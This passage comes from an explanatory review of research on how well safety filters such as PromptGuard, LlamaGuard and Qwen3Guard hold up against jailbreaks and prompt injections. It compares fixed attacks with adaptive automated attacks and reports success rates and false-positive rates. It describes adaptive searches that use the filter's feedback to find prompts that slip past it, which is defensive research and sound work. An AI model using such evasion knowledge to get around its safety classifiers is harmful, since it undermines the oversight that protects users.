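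DARWIN-Attack avoids this partly by taking ideas from outside sources. When Qi and colleagues cut off those sources, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the main models they tested, fell from 78.2% to 52.0%, even though it still had other methods for inventing strategies. Its search also has limits that real attackers don't share. A strategy that would fool the filter but fails against the small test model never enters the pool, and the model that writes the prompts has only 7 billion parameters. If DARWIN did level off, these limits would be a plausible explanation.

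To find out why a filter has stopped improving, researchers can test it against a new attacker that uses different methods. If attack success jumps, the old attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack.

### Filters against attacks designed for them

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. When Nasr and colleagues tailored the attack method to each defense and used a large computing budget, most defenses failed more than 90% of the time.

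Four of the 12 were separate filters. An automated search that could see each filter's decision and confidence score succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful prompts looked so ordinary that a filter could not have flagged them without also blocking many harmless ones. These tests used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads for a user, so the rates may not carry over to jailbreaks.

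Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report more favorable results in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They disguised 417 harmful requests using ten published jailbreak methods and sent them through six filters. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. The two strictest filters, PromptGuard and OpenAI's o3 model used as a filter, let through under 5% of the prompts in most cases.

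PromptGuard's result means little because it also flagged every harmless prompt in the study. o3 flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. LlamaGuard was more balanced, flagging 6%, but it missed between 13% and 45% of the prompts from one attack that disguises requests as code. Blocking every prompt that any of the six filters flagged would stop almost every attack, but the system would be unusable because PromptGuard would block all the harmless prompts too.

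The two studies mainly differ in what the attackers were trying to beat. Most of the jailbreaks that Xin and colleagues tested were designed to get past a main model's training, not a filter, and the researchers had a limited budget for repeated attempts. PromptGuard, which both studies tested, caught nearly all the ready-made jailbreaks, but the search by Nasr and colleagues beat it over 90% of the time. The tasks differed between the studies, and the versions of PromptGuard probably did too.

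DARWIN supplies the missing comparison between fixed and adaptive jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, when they arrived as written. DARWIN-Attack, allowed up to 60 attempts per request, got 99.7% of HarmBench's requests past the same filter and needed fewer than three attempts on average. DARWIN-Guard's 95.0% score on public benchmarks was also measured on fixed prompts. The adaptive attackers it faced were earlier and later versions of the attacker it trained with.

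Nasr and colleagues agree that training against attacks optimized during training can produce real robustness, but only against the kinds of attack included. They ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively beat all of them. A filter could therefore learn to block an automated attacker and still be easy for people to get past.
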